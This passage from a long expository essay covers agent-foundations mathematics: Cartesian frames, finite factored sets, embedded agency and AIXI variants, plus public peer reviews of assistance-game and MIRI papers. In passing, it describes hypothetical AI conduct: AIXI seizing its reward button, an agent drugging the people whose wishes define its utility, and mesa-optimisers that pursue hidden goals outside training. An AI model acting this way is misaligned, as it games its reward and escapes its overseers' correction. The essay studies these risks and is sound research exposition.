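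The theorem suggests that the facts an agent observes come earlier in time than those it controls. In chess, White can't make her first move depend on Black's reply, so she doesn't observe the reply in the frame for her whole game. If we treat her first move as part of the environment, we get a frame for the rest of her game, in which she does observe the reply.

### Morphisms and subagents

To compare frames, the theory uses morphisms. A morphism from *C* = (*A*, *E*, ·) to *D* = (*B*, *F*, ⋆) is a pair of functions, *g* from *A* to *B* and *h* from *F* to *E*, such that

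*a* · *h*(*f*) = *g*(*a*) ⋆ *f* for every *a* in *A* and *f* in *F*.

The function *g* translates the options of *C*'s agent into options of *D*'s agent, and *h* translates the options of *D*'s environment into options of *C*'s. The equation requires the resulting world to be the same whichever translation is applied. A morphism is therefore an interface that lets *C*'s agent stand in for *D*'s. One morphism goes from the night-before frame to the window frame and leaves both the umbrella and the weather unchanged. No morphism goes the other way, because someone who packs the night before has no option corresponding to "umbrella only if it rains". If there is a morphism from *C* to *D*, then *D*'s agent is at least as powerful as *C*'s.

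*C*'s agent is a subagent of *D*'s if, for every option *e* of *C*'s environment, some morphism from *C* to *D* has *h*(*f*) = *e* for some *f*. Put less formally, *C*'s agent is playing a game whose outcomes are choices by *D*'s agent. This covers two relationships that seem quite different:

- An additive subagent is the same agent after a commitment. In the example that Garrabrant and colleagues give in their 2021 paper, a driver can take the seaside road, the highway or a country road. If she promises to avoid the country road, her table loses a row and the weather columns stay the same.
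- A multiplicative subagent is a member of a team. Her teammates' choices move into her environment, alongside whatever the team as a whole was facing.

They prove that every subagent relationship combines these two: any subagent is a member of a team that has made a commitment.

The same worlds can be divided in several ways. In one example, a robot makes tea or coffee while its owner fetches lemon or milk. There are four possible worlds, one for each combination, and the robot and its owner both like only tea with lemon and coffee with milk.

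| Who counts as the agent | Rows | Columns | Can it ensure a good pairing? | What it observes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot | Tea, coffee | Lemon, milk | No | Nothing |
| The owner | Lemon, milk | Tea, coffee | No | Nothing |
| Robot and owner together | All four combinations | One | Yes | Nothing |
| A guest who does neither | One | All four combinations | No | Everything |

The owner's frame is the dual of the robot's, meaning that the rows and columns are exchanged. The robot and the owner are each multiplicative subagents of the pair. All four frames are equally valid in the theory. Kenton and colleagues' method for discovering agents, by contrast, would return a single agent here, because the robot and the owner share a utility. Frames have no utilities, so they can describe the robot both as part of a larger agent and as an agent in its own right.

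Two agents can be subagents of each other. Suppose Alice can choose cake, choose pie, or let Bob decide. She is a member of the team of Alice and Bob, which chooses cake or pie, so she is a subagent of the team. But if Alice commits to deciding for herself, she has the same two options as the team, so the team is also a subagent of Alice.

The set of worlds can change too. Suppose we care only whether the traveller ends up dry or wet. If she packs the night before, she stays dry in both columns if she takes the umbrella, and gets wet only in rain if she leaves it. If she looks out of the window first, "umbrella only if it rains" now gives the same row as "umbrella", and "umbrella only if it is sunny" gives the same row as "no umbrella". Duplicate rows count as one option, so the two frames are equivalent, and looking outside doesn't help her if all that matters is staying dry. Garrabrant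 and colleagues hope that this will help answer the statistician Leonard Savage's question of what guarantees that the best choice in a simplified description is still best in a more detailed one.

### An old object with a new reading

Cartesian frames are Chu spaces, which come from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. Po-Hsiang Chu worked them out in 1979 as a graduate student of Michael Barr. A Chu space is a table whose entries come from some fixed set. For example, a table can describe a topological space if its rows are points, its columns are open sets and each entry shows whether the point belongs to the set. The maps between such tables, called morphisms, are then continuous functions.

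Cartesian frames take their table, morphisms and dual from Chu spaces, and the ways of combining frames closely match the operations of linear logic. Garrabrant added the interpretation of rows as choices and the definitions of ensuring, controlling, observing and being a subagent.

Frames also resemble the better-known decision tables of decision theory, which pair acts with states of the world, and two-player games in normal form, which pair the players' strategies. A normal-form game lists each player's complete strategies without the order of moves, and Garrabrant wanted to know how much of that order one could recover from the pattern of repeated entries. He compared this with Pearl's work, which recovers causal arrows from a joint probability distribution.

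### Compared with a POMDP

| | POMDP | Cartesian frame |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the agent | Fixed by its lists of actions and observations | Differs from frame to frame |
| Observations | A given set, with probabilities | Derived from the agent's options |
| Time | Numbered steps | Not part of the definition |
| Uncertainty | Probabilities of states and observations | A set of columns, with no weights |
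| Goal | A reward function | None |

To write a POMDP as a frame, we would make each complete policy a row and each full history a world. The number of rows grows quickly. One step gives the number of actions to the power of the number of possible observations, so two actions and two observations give the four rows of the window table. The coordinator's list of decision rules in an assistance game grows similarly.

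The translation also loses the probabilities. The drinks robot benefits from seeing its owner's mug only because the mug is evidence of her taste. In a frame, each combination of taste and mug is a column, and the columns have no probabilities. The robot can still make its choice of drink depend on the mug, but the frame doesn't represent why that would help.

Garrabrant and colleagues list probabilities as future work and point out that without them the theory can't express the claim that an agent maximises expected utility. They expect utilities to be easier to add. The theory describes what an agent could do but doesn't predict what it will do. It has no account of learning, since a frame doesn't change with experience, and no algorithm for finding the frames that suit a physical system such as a trained neural network. It also assumes free choice between options without explaining it.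 A deterministic program takes only one action in a given situation, so someone has to decide which other actions count as its options before writing the table.

### Finite factored sets

Garrabrant's next theory, presented in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021), kept the set of worlds but dropped the division into agent and environment. A variable is any way of sorting the worlds into groups, and a factorisation is a set of variables such that choosing a value for each picks out exactly one world. For the traveller's four worlds, "umbrella or not" and "rain or sun" form a factorisation. So do "rain or sun" and "does the umbrella match the weather?". The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it, and one variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's. If umbrella and weather are the factors, both come before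 the match, because the match depends on both.

Statistics can reveal which factorisation to use. Suppose the traveller packs an umbrella on 30% of nights, whatever the weather, and it rains on 20% of days. Umbrella and weather are then independent, but whether they match depends on each of them. For example, they match on 30% of rainy days and 70% of sunny ones. In the theory, this pattern implies that the umbrella and the weather came first. The main theorem is the counterpart of d-separation in Pearl's graphs. It shows that two variables have separate histories exactly when they are independent in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. A more general version covers independence given a third variable.

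Given just these three variables and no hidden common causes, Pearl's method would find the same order, but someone has to supply the variables. Four worlds allow 14 variables that distinguish at least two of the worlds. Many of these variables determine one another, and Garrabrant argues that Pearl's approach has no way to infer an order among variables so closely related. But factored sets handle interventions less easily. Pearl can replace the equation for the match and leave the umbrella and the weather alone. In a factored set, no world has an umbrella, rain and no match, so changing the match means changing either the umbrella or the weather, and the theory doesn't determine which.

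A factored set with two factors is in effect a Cartesian frame without a label for which factor is the agent, and representing a team member's place in a team takes three factors. Garrabrant considers factored sets, the newer theory, more successful than Cartesian frames at describing time, but they still have a gap. If the traveller packs an umbrella half the time, independently of the weather, and it rains half the time, then any two of umbrella, weather and whether they match are independent, so the statistics don't distinguish the factors from the variable they determine. Garrabrant had hoped to use a logical inductor's probabilities to infer which logical facts depend on which, and he expects this case to come up often there. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2025) has since developed the idea behind factored sets for general families of independent random quantities and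 related it to d-separation and structural causal models.

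## Whether the agent–environment boundary forced new mathematics

Cartesian frames let a modeller draw an agent's boundary in many places, and factored sets do without one. Both reflect a view that the fixed boundary in older models held safety research back. The usual argument for that view draws on Demski and Garrabrant's survey of embedded agency:

1. Standard models of rational action put the agent outside its world.
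2. Some safety problems arise because a real agent is inside its world. It is smaller than the world, others can model it, the world can alter it, and it may contain parts with aims of their own.
3. No extension of the standard models can state these problems.
4. So safety research needed new mathematics.

Demski and Garrabrant argue directly for the first two claims. On the third, they write only that nobody yet understands embedded agents even in theory. But whether objects like reflective oracles were necessary or one option among several depends on the third claim.

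### The agent outside its world

AIXI is a clear example of the boundary. It considers every program that could have turned its past actions into the observations and rewards (percepts) it received, gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No percept can change the rule AIXI uses to choose. More generally, picking the best action means maximising a function from actions to outcomes. An agent inside the world has no such function, because it will take only one particular action in that world.

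The best objection is that the boundary is only a choice of description. A POMDP's state can include a robot's battery, arm and even a fault in its processor. Demski and Garrabrant concede that anyone who writes down a decision problem also draws a boundary, because the problem describes a world with a gap that different agents can fill. They reply that the agent can't do the same from the inside, because it doesn't observe where the gap is.

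The boundary wasn't universal before 2015, either. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which models the agent's implementation as a program running on a computer, and several papers from 2011 and 2012 in which Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied agents embedded in their environments.

### What goes wrong inside

The five-and-ten problem is the strongest example of a problem that arises because the agent is part of its environment. An agent that wants as much money as possible can take a $5 note or a $10 note. It knows its own program, which searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more than taking the $10. If the program finds a proof, the agent takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

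Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. Both halves of P would then be true, the second because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this. By Löb's theorem, axioms that prove "if P is provable, then P is true" also prove P. The proof therefore exists, and an agent that searches long enough takes the $5. More thinking time doesn't help, because the agent's own choice makes the bad reasoning correct.

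Being predictable also causes problems for an agent. In another of their examples, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then gives his honest probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she shows only low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 on high cards and nothing on low ones, an average of 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob answers ½ and she always loses 25 cents. But once she holds a low card, showing it would reduce her loss to zero. She gets the 25-cent average only if she keeps a low card hidden anyway and Bob expects her to.

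These examples bear on safety only indirectly. Demski and Garrabrant use the example of an agent failing to take a $10 note to expose a gap in the theory of choice. They don't expect intelligent machines to make this mistake, and they point out that people don't. An influence diagram can also express the card game, with Alice's disclosure rule as a single decision she makes before the deal.

Other problems on their list don't depend on the agent being inside its environment. Under Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks what we want stops tracking it when someone optimises it hard, and this also happens when the agent is outside its environment. One partial remedy, the quantilizer, needs only ordinary probability. The designer specifies a distribution over actions whose average error is at most *c*, and the agent picks at random from the fraction *f* of it that looks best. On average, the agent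 then overestimates an action's value by at most *c*/*f*, which is 10 points if *c* is 0.1 points and the agent picks from the top 1%. It is hard to find a distribution that the designer can trust.

### Letting AIXI predict its own actions

AIXI's hypotheses do not include AIXI itself, because every hypothesis is a program that can at least be approximated from below, and AIXI is harder to compute than that. This does little harm to its predictions. If AIXI gives a predictor a prior weight of 1/1,000, its total prediction loss exceeds that predictor's by at most about 10 bits in any world. But the known guarantees about its actions assume that the true world is among its hypotheses.

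The most direct repair is to treat the agent's actions as part of the data. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analysed such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. It uses Solomonoff's prior to predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this approach would fail.

Since joint AIXI is also harder to compute than its own hypotheses, no guarantee covers its actions, and Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary choose them. In their very simple environment, the agent picks 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. This is the copying sequence on which ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail, with actions as the unpredictable bits and rewards as the copies. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the rewards it receives shrinks to zero, while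 the probability that ordinary AIXI gives to them stays above a fixed positive level.

Rescaling the probabilities in Solomonoff's prior removes this failure in deterministic environments. They add up to less than 1 because some programs never output another bit. If joint AIXI rescales them to add up to 1 at every step, its predictions converge to the truth in any deterministic environment that a program can generate, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that mislead it.

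This result gives limited support to the claim that AIXI could not be extended. The simplest extension has a provable flaw, but only against an adversary, and a standard adjustment repairs part of it. A reflective oracle, which is a new kind of object, does better. It lets AIXI include its own behaviour among its hypotheses, so its actions don't have to be treated as adversarial. Wyeth and Hutter call this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated, but they see a serious limitation in its assumption of unlimited computation, which makes it unclear how the approach would deal with an agent improving itself.

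### Bits on a tape and arrows in a graph

Orseau and Ring went further in 2012 with their "space-time embedded" agent. In its most extreme form, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment, so the environment can read, overwrite or erase it. Their formalism uses the same theory of computation as AIXI and can describe an environment that damages the agent, which counts against the claim that the problems can't be stated with existing tools.

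*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* calls the framework elegant, but Wyeth and Hutter write that although it seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, it assumes so little that they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence. Demski and Garrabrant object that it measures an agent's intelligence from the standpoint of a very capable designer who looks at reality from outside and chooses which agent to place there; this moves the boundary from the agent to the designer.

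Causal graphs can also state some embedded problems. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. We can draw a node for the shared program, with an arrow to each player's choice, much like the mechanism nodes in causal games. The graph then separates three ways to evaluate a choice:

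- Intervene on the agent's own action, which cuts the arrow from the program. If the twin cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns 2*p* and defecting earns 2*p* + 1, so the agent defects.
- Condition on the action, which makes it evidence about the program. Cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, so the agent cooperates.
- Intervene on the program. Both choices change together, and the agent again cooperates.

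In 2015, Tom Everitt, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter extended the first two rules to sequences of decisions. Everitt later worked on causal incentive analysis.

The graph doesn't determine which rule is right, and someone outside the problem has to draw it. The graph also hides the difficulty of the five-and-ten problem, because setting the action to "take the $10" gives $10. The agent in that problem knows its program and can deduce that it won't take the $10, so it has to reason about what would follow from something logically impossible. Pearl's interventions change physical causes and don't specify how to change what a given program outputs on a given input.

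### An agent that is uncertain about itself

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google, is the best test because it starts from standard Bayesian reinforcement learning and changes what the agent has beliefs about. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to possible environments, which produce percepts in response to its actions, whereas an embedded one assigns them to possible universes, which produce both the percepts and the agent's actions. When the embedded agent acts, it raises the probability of the universes in which that action was likely, so it learns about the world from its own actions as well as its percepts.

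The agent chooses an action by conditioning on each option and comparing what it would then expect to see, which is evidential decision theory. The Google researchers chose this over causal decision theory partly because it allows new forms of cooperation. They also argue that it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support interventions.

Their example is a repeated version of the twin game in which each agent cares only about the current round. Each agent starts with a 10% probability that its opponent is a copy of itself and a 90% probability that the opponent is an independent draw from a pool of strategies. Half of the pool defects in the first round, and each further round of mutual defection eliminates half of the remaining strategies. Both agents defect at first. Copies always make the same move, while independent opponents may not, so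 the probability *c* that the opponent is a copy rises to 18%, 31%, 47% and then 64% over four rounds. Cooperating is worth 2*c* − 1 points more than defecting, which is positive once *c* exceeds 50%, so both agents cooperate from the fifth round onwards.

This outcome depends on the prior. If a fifth of the pool always defects against a defector, the probability of a copy never exceeds about 36%, and the agents defect forever. The researchers argue that simplicity favours a high starting probability of a copy, because a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity.

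Cooperation between twins is not a Nash equilibrium, because either twin would gain by defecting alone. The paper therefore defines two new equilibria. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best given its own beliefs about universes, and those beliefs agree with everything that actually happens. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents also share one distribution over possible universes, which determines what would follow from an action that nobody takes.

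That distribution matters because an agent that is certain to cooperate gives defection a probability of zero, so conditioning on defection means dividing zero by zero. The definition avoids this by using beliefs in which the twins defect together with a small probability ε, then letting ε shrink to zero. For every such ε, "I defect" implies "my twin defects", so defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is worth 2, which makes mutual cooperation an embedded equilibrium. In repeated games, agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria. If they all share one prior, they also converge to approximate embedded equilibria.

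The embedded theory departs less from the standard one than its new vocabulary suggests. If an agent's beliefs about itself carry no information about its environment, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent. An ordinary agent can also cooperate with its twin if its hypotheses include an environment that copies its move. That hypothesis is false, since one twin's move doesn't cause the other's, but it leads to the same behaviour. The researchers prove that in their general setting, where agents learn about rewards by experience, the two theories allow the same subjective equilibria. The embedded theory gives a better reason to expect the twin to make the same move.

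Their framework also reproduces a version of the five-and-ten problem. In that general setting, any fixed, non-random policies form a subjective embedded equilibrium under some set of beliefs. An agent that always takes the $5 is in equilibrium if it believes that taking the $10 would bring disaster, because it never tests that belief. Ordinary Bayesian agents have the same weakness, so the error doesn't come from making the agent part of its universe, and doing so doesn't fix it.

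A new object becomes necessary only at the end of the paper. The twin example works with ordinary strategies because the agents' eventual behaviour is already in the pool. But the researchers also want beliefs that cover every computable universe and the universes that contain such agents, and the usual Solomonoff-style class excludes these agents, as it does AIXI. One of their solutions adapts the reflective oracle to universes. The other, the reflective universal inductor, is an oracle that reports whether the agent's own mixture of hypotheses gives the next bit a probability above some threshold.

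Each oracle has advantages. The inductor ignores programs that never finish, whereas a reflective oracle may assign their missing probability arbitrarily. But reflective oracles allow different priors and unlimited planning, while all agents that use the inductor must share one prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

### Which problems needed a new object

The claim that no extension can state the problems of embedded agents is too strong. Different problems needed different amounts of new mathematics:

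| Problem | What extension achieved | What a new object achieved |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could seize its reward signal | Removes the incentive in simple designs | Not needed |
| The agent meets a copy of itself | Makes cooperation an equilibrium | Extends this to all computable universes |
| The agent is one of its own hypotheses | Learns deterministic environments, after rescaling | A full solution, but uncomputable |
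| The agent hasn't worked out what its beliefs imply | Beliefs that swing back and forth | Logical inductors |
| The agent must compare actions it knows it won't take | Trying actions at random, which can mislead | No accepted answer |
| The agent must trust a more capable successor | Results for agents that aim only for "good enough" | No general answer |
| The agent contains parts with other aims | Ways to identify some of the parts | No general answer |

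AIXI would try to take over a button that delivers its reward. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed a remedy: an agent that instead scores each plan with its present utility function, and so rates a plan to tamper with that function as bad. The frozen reward function in causal incentive analysis works the same way. Such an agent might still try to change the people whose wishes define the utility, for example with a drug that makes them easy to satisfy. Path-specific objectives are one attempt to prevent that.

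The best case for new mathematics is uncertainty about logic. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no computable probability distribution can be consistent with a rich enough mathematical theory. A reasoner that starts with a computable prior and updates on each new proof therefore has no correct hypothesis to settle on, and its beliefs can oscillate forever. Some Bayesian rule has to be relaxed, and logical induction relaxes the "no Dutch book" condition. The case for reflective oracles is similar but narrower, since it applies only when an agent's hypotheses must include equally powerful agents. The Google researchers' second oracle shows that even then, the problem did not require one particular mathematical object.

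An agent facing the five-and-ten problem can learn what the $10 is worth by sometimes taking it at random, but random exploration can mislead an agent about what would happen if it adopted an action as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read his source code. A random theft may go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't predict it or treats it as an anomaly. The applicant would learn that stealing pays, but if he made it his policy, the interviewer would see this and not hire him. Cartesian frames don't help either, since they take the agent's options as given.

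Trusting a successor is hard for a related reason. We'd like an agent to trust that a more capable version of itself will pursue its goals, without being able to predict what that version will do. Standard Bayesian theory can't separate trust from prediction, because an agent that knows every consequence of its beliefs and knows that its successor is rational can already predict the successor's actions. A proof-based agent that trusts its future self because it trusts its own proofs ends up with inconsistent beliefs, again by Löb's theorem. One that trusts its future self without a reason may put off a task forever, since it can always expect to do it later.

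Assistance games have the same difficulty on the human's side. Demski and Garrabrant imagine one with a toddler, whose goals may rest on a confused picture of the world and who might seem to want almost anything, depending on how you phrase the question. The toddler may have no definite θ for the robot to infer.

The problem of subsystems with their own goals has the least theory behind it. A system that builds houses might create a subsystem whose only goal is to build good stairs. Training can also produce such a subsystem by accident, because it searches through many possible programs and may find one that is itself searching for something. Researchers call such a program a mesa-optimiser. It scores well on the training examples but may pursue a different goal elsewhere. Kenton and colleagues' method for discovering agents is a first step, but nobody knows in advance which variables a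 modeller must include to reveal a mesa-optimiser in a large neural network.

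## What reviewers said about each kind of work

Researchers may need a new mathematical object and still fail to persuade anyone outside their group to accept it. Most peer reviews stay private, but two public sets from 2016 cover both kinds of work. NeurIPS published its four reviews of the assistance-game paper, and a funder published nine reviews of three MIRI papers. If familiar formalisms make work easier to accept, the NeurIPS reviewers should have had little trouble understanding what the assistance game was for, while reviewers of the MIRI papers should have struggled to see the purpose of the new formalisms.

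### Four reviews of the assistance game

All four reviewers at NIPS 2016 (now NeurIPS) recognised the area of research the paper belonged to. One summarised it as a model for learning from demonstration and another as IRL inside a cooperative two-player game. A third noted that the framework covered both IRL and optimal teaching, and wrote, "I like this general unifying framework and the insight it provides". None of them asked why a robot should infer rewards from behaviour.

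The reviewers were less impressed by the mathematics. One found the theory "quite straightforward" and some proofs hand-wavy, and another thought the results weren't particularly deep. A third called the whole contribution doubtful and wrote that the proof of the coordinator reduction was either wrong or unclear. This reviewer objected that the robot is supposed to simulate the coordinator, but the coordinator's actions include a decision rule for the human, which the robot can't carry out. The objection can be answered, because the robot only has to work out which rule the coordinator would issue, and the human carries it out. The same reviewer rejected the proof of another theorem without naming a faulty step.

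Two reviewers questioned the evidence. One wanted an experiment with real data, and asked whether the counterexample to acting alone worked only because the human and the robot had different actions available. The grid experiment suggests not, since teaching also helped when both players moved around the same map. The other reviewer asked whether teaching did better in that experiment only because the human could demonstrate only one route. That is plausible, because several routes might have shown the robot more of the map.

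Only one reviewer mentioned the safety motivation, and only to ask for more explanation of an analogy with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. The others treated the paper as a contribution to learning from demonstration, so they could judge it without deciding whether advanced AI systems are dangerous.

The conference accepted the paper, one of 568 it took from 2,425 submissions. According to Shah, Tabibian and colleagues (2017), in *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process*, reviewers scored technical quality, novelty, potential impact and clarity separately, from 1 to 5. The public reviews contain comments but no scores, so we can't tell which of the four contributed most to its acceptance. All four reviewers rated themselves "confident", the middle of three levels, below "expert".

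### Nine reviews for a funder

The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, was deciding how much money to give MIRI. It asked MIRI for its most noteworthy recent results, requested that the selection favor newer staff, and had five of the results reviewed. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student served as external reviewers, judging novelty, correctness, difficulty, clarity and what each paper added to the theory of reasoning with limited time. Four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers judged whether the work would make AI safer. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains five external reviews and four by advisers.

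*Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, received the favourable external review. HOL is an established logic with software that checks proofs written in it. The paper lets HOL reason about its own proofs, which a program would have to do to check a new version of itself before installing it. Gödel's theorem rules out complete self-trust, so the method uses levels. Each round of updating uses up one level, so a program that must survive more rounds has to start with a stronger axiom. The reviewer called the results an important milestone and the paper exceptionally well written, and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project. The main reservation was that nobody had yet tried the method on a self-updating program.

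The two advisers who read the same paper also respected the technique, and one thought it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of. But both expected future AI systems to reason by rules of thumb and evidence rather than by proving theorems, so they doubted that the obstacle would arise. One rated the paper about as promising as other safety research, and the other rated it less promising. The established formalism helped the paper with a specialist in that formalism, but not with the advisers judging whether it mattered for safety.

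*Inductive Coherence*, by Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski and Soares, is a forerunner of logical induction. It describes a program that keeps revising its probabilities for logical sentences, respecting known logical relations along the way and becoming fully consistent in the limit. Both external reviewers understood this aim, and one explained it with the example of a distant digit of pi. The other considered the theorems correct but saw no reason to care about the properties they guarantee. That reviewer also suspected that no program could tell how close an estimate was to its final value. Garrabrant and colleagues later proved a similar limitation for logical inductors.

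The third paper, by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor, concerns a forecaster who learns the outcomes only after delays that can grow without limit, as happens when someone predicts the results of longer and longer computations. It is the only one of the three that a reviewer criticised for ignoring an existing formalism. Both external reviewers were specialists by the funder's standards. One listed about ten works on delayed feedback and wrote that their framework would have been entirely sufficient, without the paper's "unclear notation and definitions". This reviewer also said the paper had wrongly described some earlier results as needing bounded delays. The other thought the setting was so new that there was little prior work to draw on.

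### Sorting the complaints

An objection to an unfamiliar formalism is easy to confuse with an objection to what someone did with it. The external reviews of the MIRI papers and the NeurIPS reviews sort as follows:

| Complaint about | Assistance games | *Inductive Coherence* | Delays paper | HOL paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The formalism | "Nash equilibrium" suits non-cooperative games; odd that both players know *P*₀ | No argument that these are the right properties | An existing framework would do | None |
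| Relevance or use | No real data | Little help to a decision-maker with limited time | Too general and unrealistic | No worked application |
| Difficulty | Theory straightforward | Some results straightforward | A few weeks for an expert, or a day or two for a good student | None; few people could do it |
| Proofs | Two doubted | None | Gap in the main lemma | None |
| Exposition | Example comes too late; undefined symbols | Abstract doesn't state the main result precisely | Messy and hand-wavy | None |

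Reviewers doubted proofs and called theorems easy in both groups, so those complaints don't distinguish work on old formalisms from work on new ones. The first row comes closest to showing a difference. The NeurIPS reviewers accepted the model's purpose and quibbled with its details, whereas the reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* questioned the definition itself. But one NeurIPS reviewer wrote that the value of the assistance game would depend on how realistic and important the new model was, which is a milder form of nearly the same worry.

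The advisers objected more to the papers' results than to their notation. The one who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* found it better written than most conference papers but complained that it guaranteed good behaviour only eventually, so a system could satisfy the definition and still be certain of something false today. This adviser preferred work like double Q-learning, which corrects a popular learning algorithm that systematically overestimates how good its situation is. The adviser on the delays paper disliked the non-standard notation but could follow the argument, and mainly found too little in it that was new.

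### Soares's forecasts and replies

Before the reviews began, Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, sent the funder his odds that external reviewers would call each result "good", "meh" or "bad". He published them in his response, and Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, gave these chances of a "good" verdict:

- 8% for the delays paper
- 10% for the HOL paper
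- 20% for *Inductive Coherence*
- 25% for *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy
- 40% or more for the grain of truth paper, which the funder did not include in its review

The two lowest of these odds went to the delays and HOL papers, which worked inside established fields, and the highest went to the grain of truth paper, which was built on reflective oracles, a new object. Soares thought the delays paper forced a problem into online learning, where it didn't fit, and that most reviewers wouldn't understand the HOL paper, which left out its AI motivation. His only reason for the grain of truth paper's higher odds was that reviewers would find it more impressive. One likely explanation is that game theorists had posed that problem themselves.

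As Soares expected, reviewers found the mathematics in *Inductive Coherence* correct and its purpose unclear. He also predicted the complaint that the delays paper ignored standard simplifications. He was wrong about the HOL paper, but Open Philanthropy had found it particularly hard to find someone with the right background and used only one external reviewer. A less specialised reader might have reacted as he predicted.

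He also wrote that he would be surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws. But a reviewer of the delays paper found that the proof of its main lemma relied on quantities that might carry information about later outcomes, which would invalidate a key step. The reviewer suspected that the proof could be repaired with considerable effort. Soares conceded that it was "a bit lax", and Taylor published a clarification showing that the quantities depended only on earlier observations. The reviewer also said that the proof applied a bound to a random time when the bound holds only for a fixed time, and suggested a fix. Soares's reply doesn't mention this point.

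Soares answered that the existing framework differed in subtle ways that MIRI cared about, and admitted that the notation was stranger than it needed to be because "we aren't natives to this subfield". He had a stronger reply to the suggestion that a standard algorithm, the exponentially weighted average, would have worked. This algorithm gives each forecaster exponentially less weight as that forecaster's total errors grow.

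The existing algorithm fails when outcomes come in blocks, each ten times as long as the last and either all ones or all zeros, and the forecaster sees a block's outcomes only when it ends. Similar blocks upset a logical inductor's calibration. The best forecast for a new block is always ½. But after a block of 1,000 ones, a forecaster who always says 1 has a total squared error of at most 111, while one who always says ½ has about 278. The algorithm therefore begins the next block almost certain of ones, and it is badly wrong half the time. Soares wrote that making old errors count for less doesn't fix this, and that the paper had already discussed the example. The reviewer had a good case that existing definitions could state the problem, but the existing algorithm did not solve it.

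Soares agreed with much of the rest. He accepted that *Inductive Coherence* lacked natural examples and that neither paper on logical uncertainty was compelling alone. He wrote that the two were interesting together because the simple method for respecting logical relations and the simple method for learning statistical patterns didn't combine, and the attempt to combine them led to logical induction. He replied to the complaint about running time that the earlier ideals of induction were uncomputable, so even a slow computable method was progress. He also defended working where established methods fit badly. MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative" and the criticisms as mostly reasonable.

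Open Philanthropy concluded that the reviewed work was technically nontrivial but, apart from the HOL paper, unimpressive. It compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student could produce in one to three years without a supervisor. It gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years that it had considered.

### How much weight the reviews can bear

One conference acceptance is weak evidence about a paper. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, sent 10% of the submissions to NeurIPS 2021 to two separate committees. Of the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews came out, the committees disagreed about 203, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. An experiment at the 2014 conference found nearly the same. Another committee could easily have rejected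 the assistance-game paper, which had four lukewarm reviews.

Later papers on reward learning met similar reactions. Inverse reward design, by the group behind assistance games, treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about what the designer really wants. One NIPS (2017) reviewer welcomed it as an "extension of the well-studied inverse reinforcement learning" and asked for an experiment beyond toy problems. Another thought the notation hid a serious confusion about Bayes' rule, and raised the paper's score after the authors explained. Another paper offered a "unifying formalism" for reward learning. According to its NeurIPS (2020) meta-review, reviewers first wondered whether it was more than a literature review with a framework attached, but the authors' response persuaded them that it was.

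Those authors could reply to their reviewers before the conference decided. Soares wrote his point-by-point replies after Open Philanthropy had decided, although MIRI's staff had talked with the funder at length before then. The timing may matter little, since Shah and colleagues found that reviewers' scores in 2016 hardly changed after authors replied.

A fair comparison would also need reviews of rejected papers that extended IRL, but the nearest thing is one researcher's recollection. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later* describes a paper on an assistance game in which the human discovers her tastes only by trying things. ICML rejected the paper in 2018. According to the essay, reviewers objected that the framework was general while most experiments were on bandit problems, which are repeated choices among options with unknown average payoffs. They asked what the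 practical lessons were and whether there were theorems, and many misunderstood which player the learning algorithm controlled. The researcher also admits writing much of the paper in the last few days.

The revised paper kept only the bandit problems and added theorems, and a smaller robotics conference accepted it. It also dropped every mention of assistance games, which the sequel, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, calls an overreaction to the reviewers. Reviewers could still see an extension of IRL and POMDPs as an unfamiliar framework without a clear use. The author switched to an even more familiar problem and added the theorems at the same time, so it is unclear which change persuaded the reviewers.

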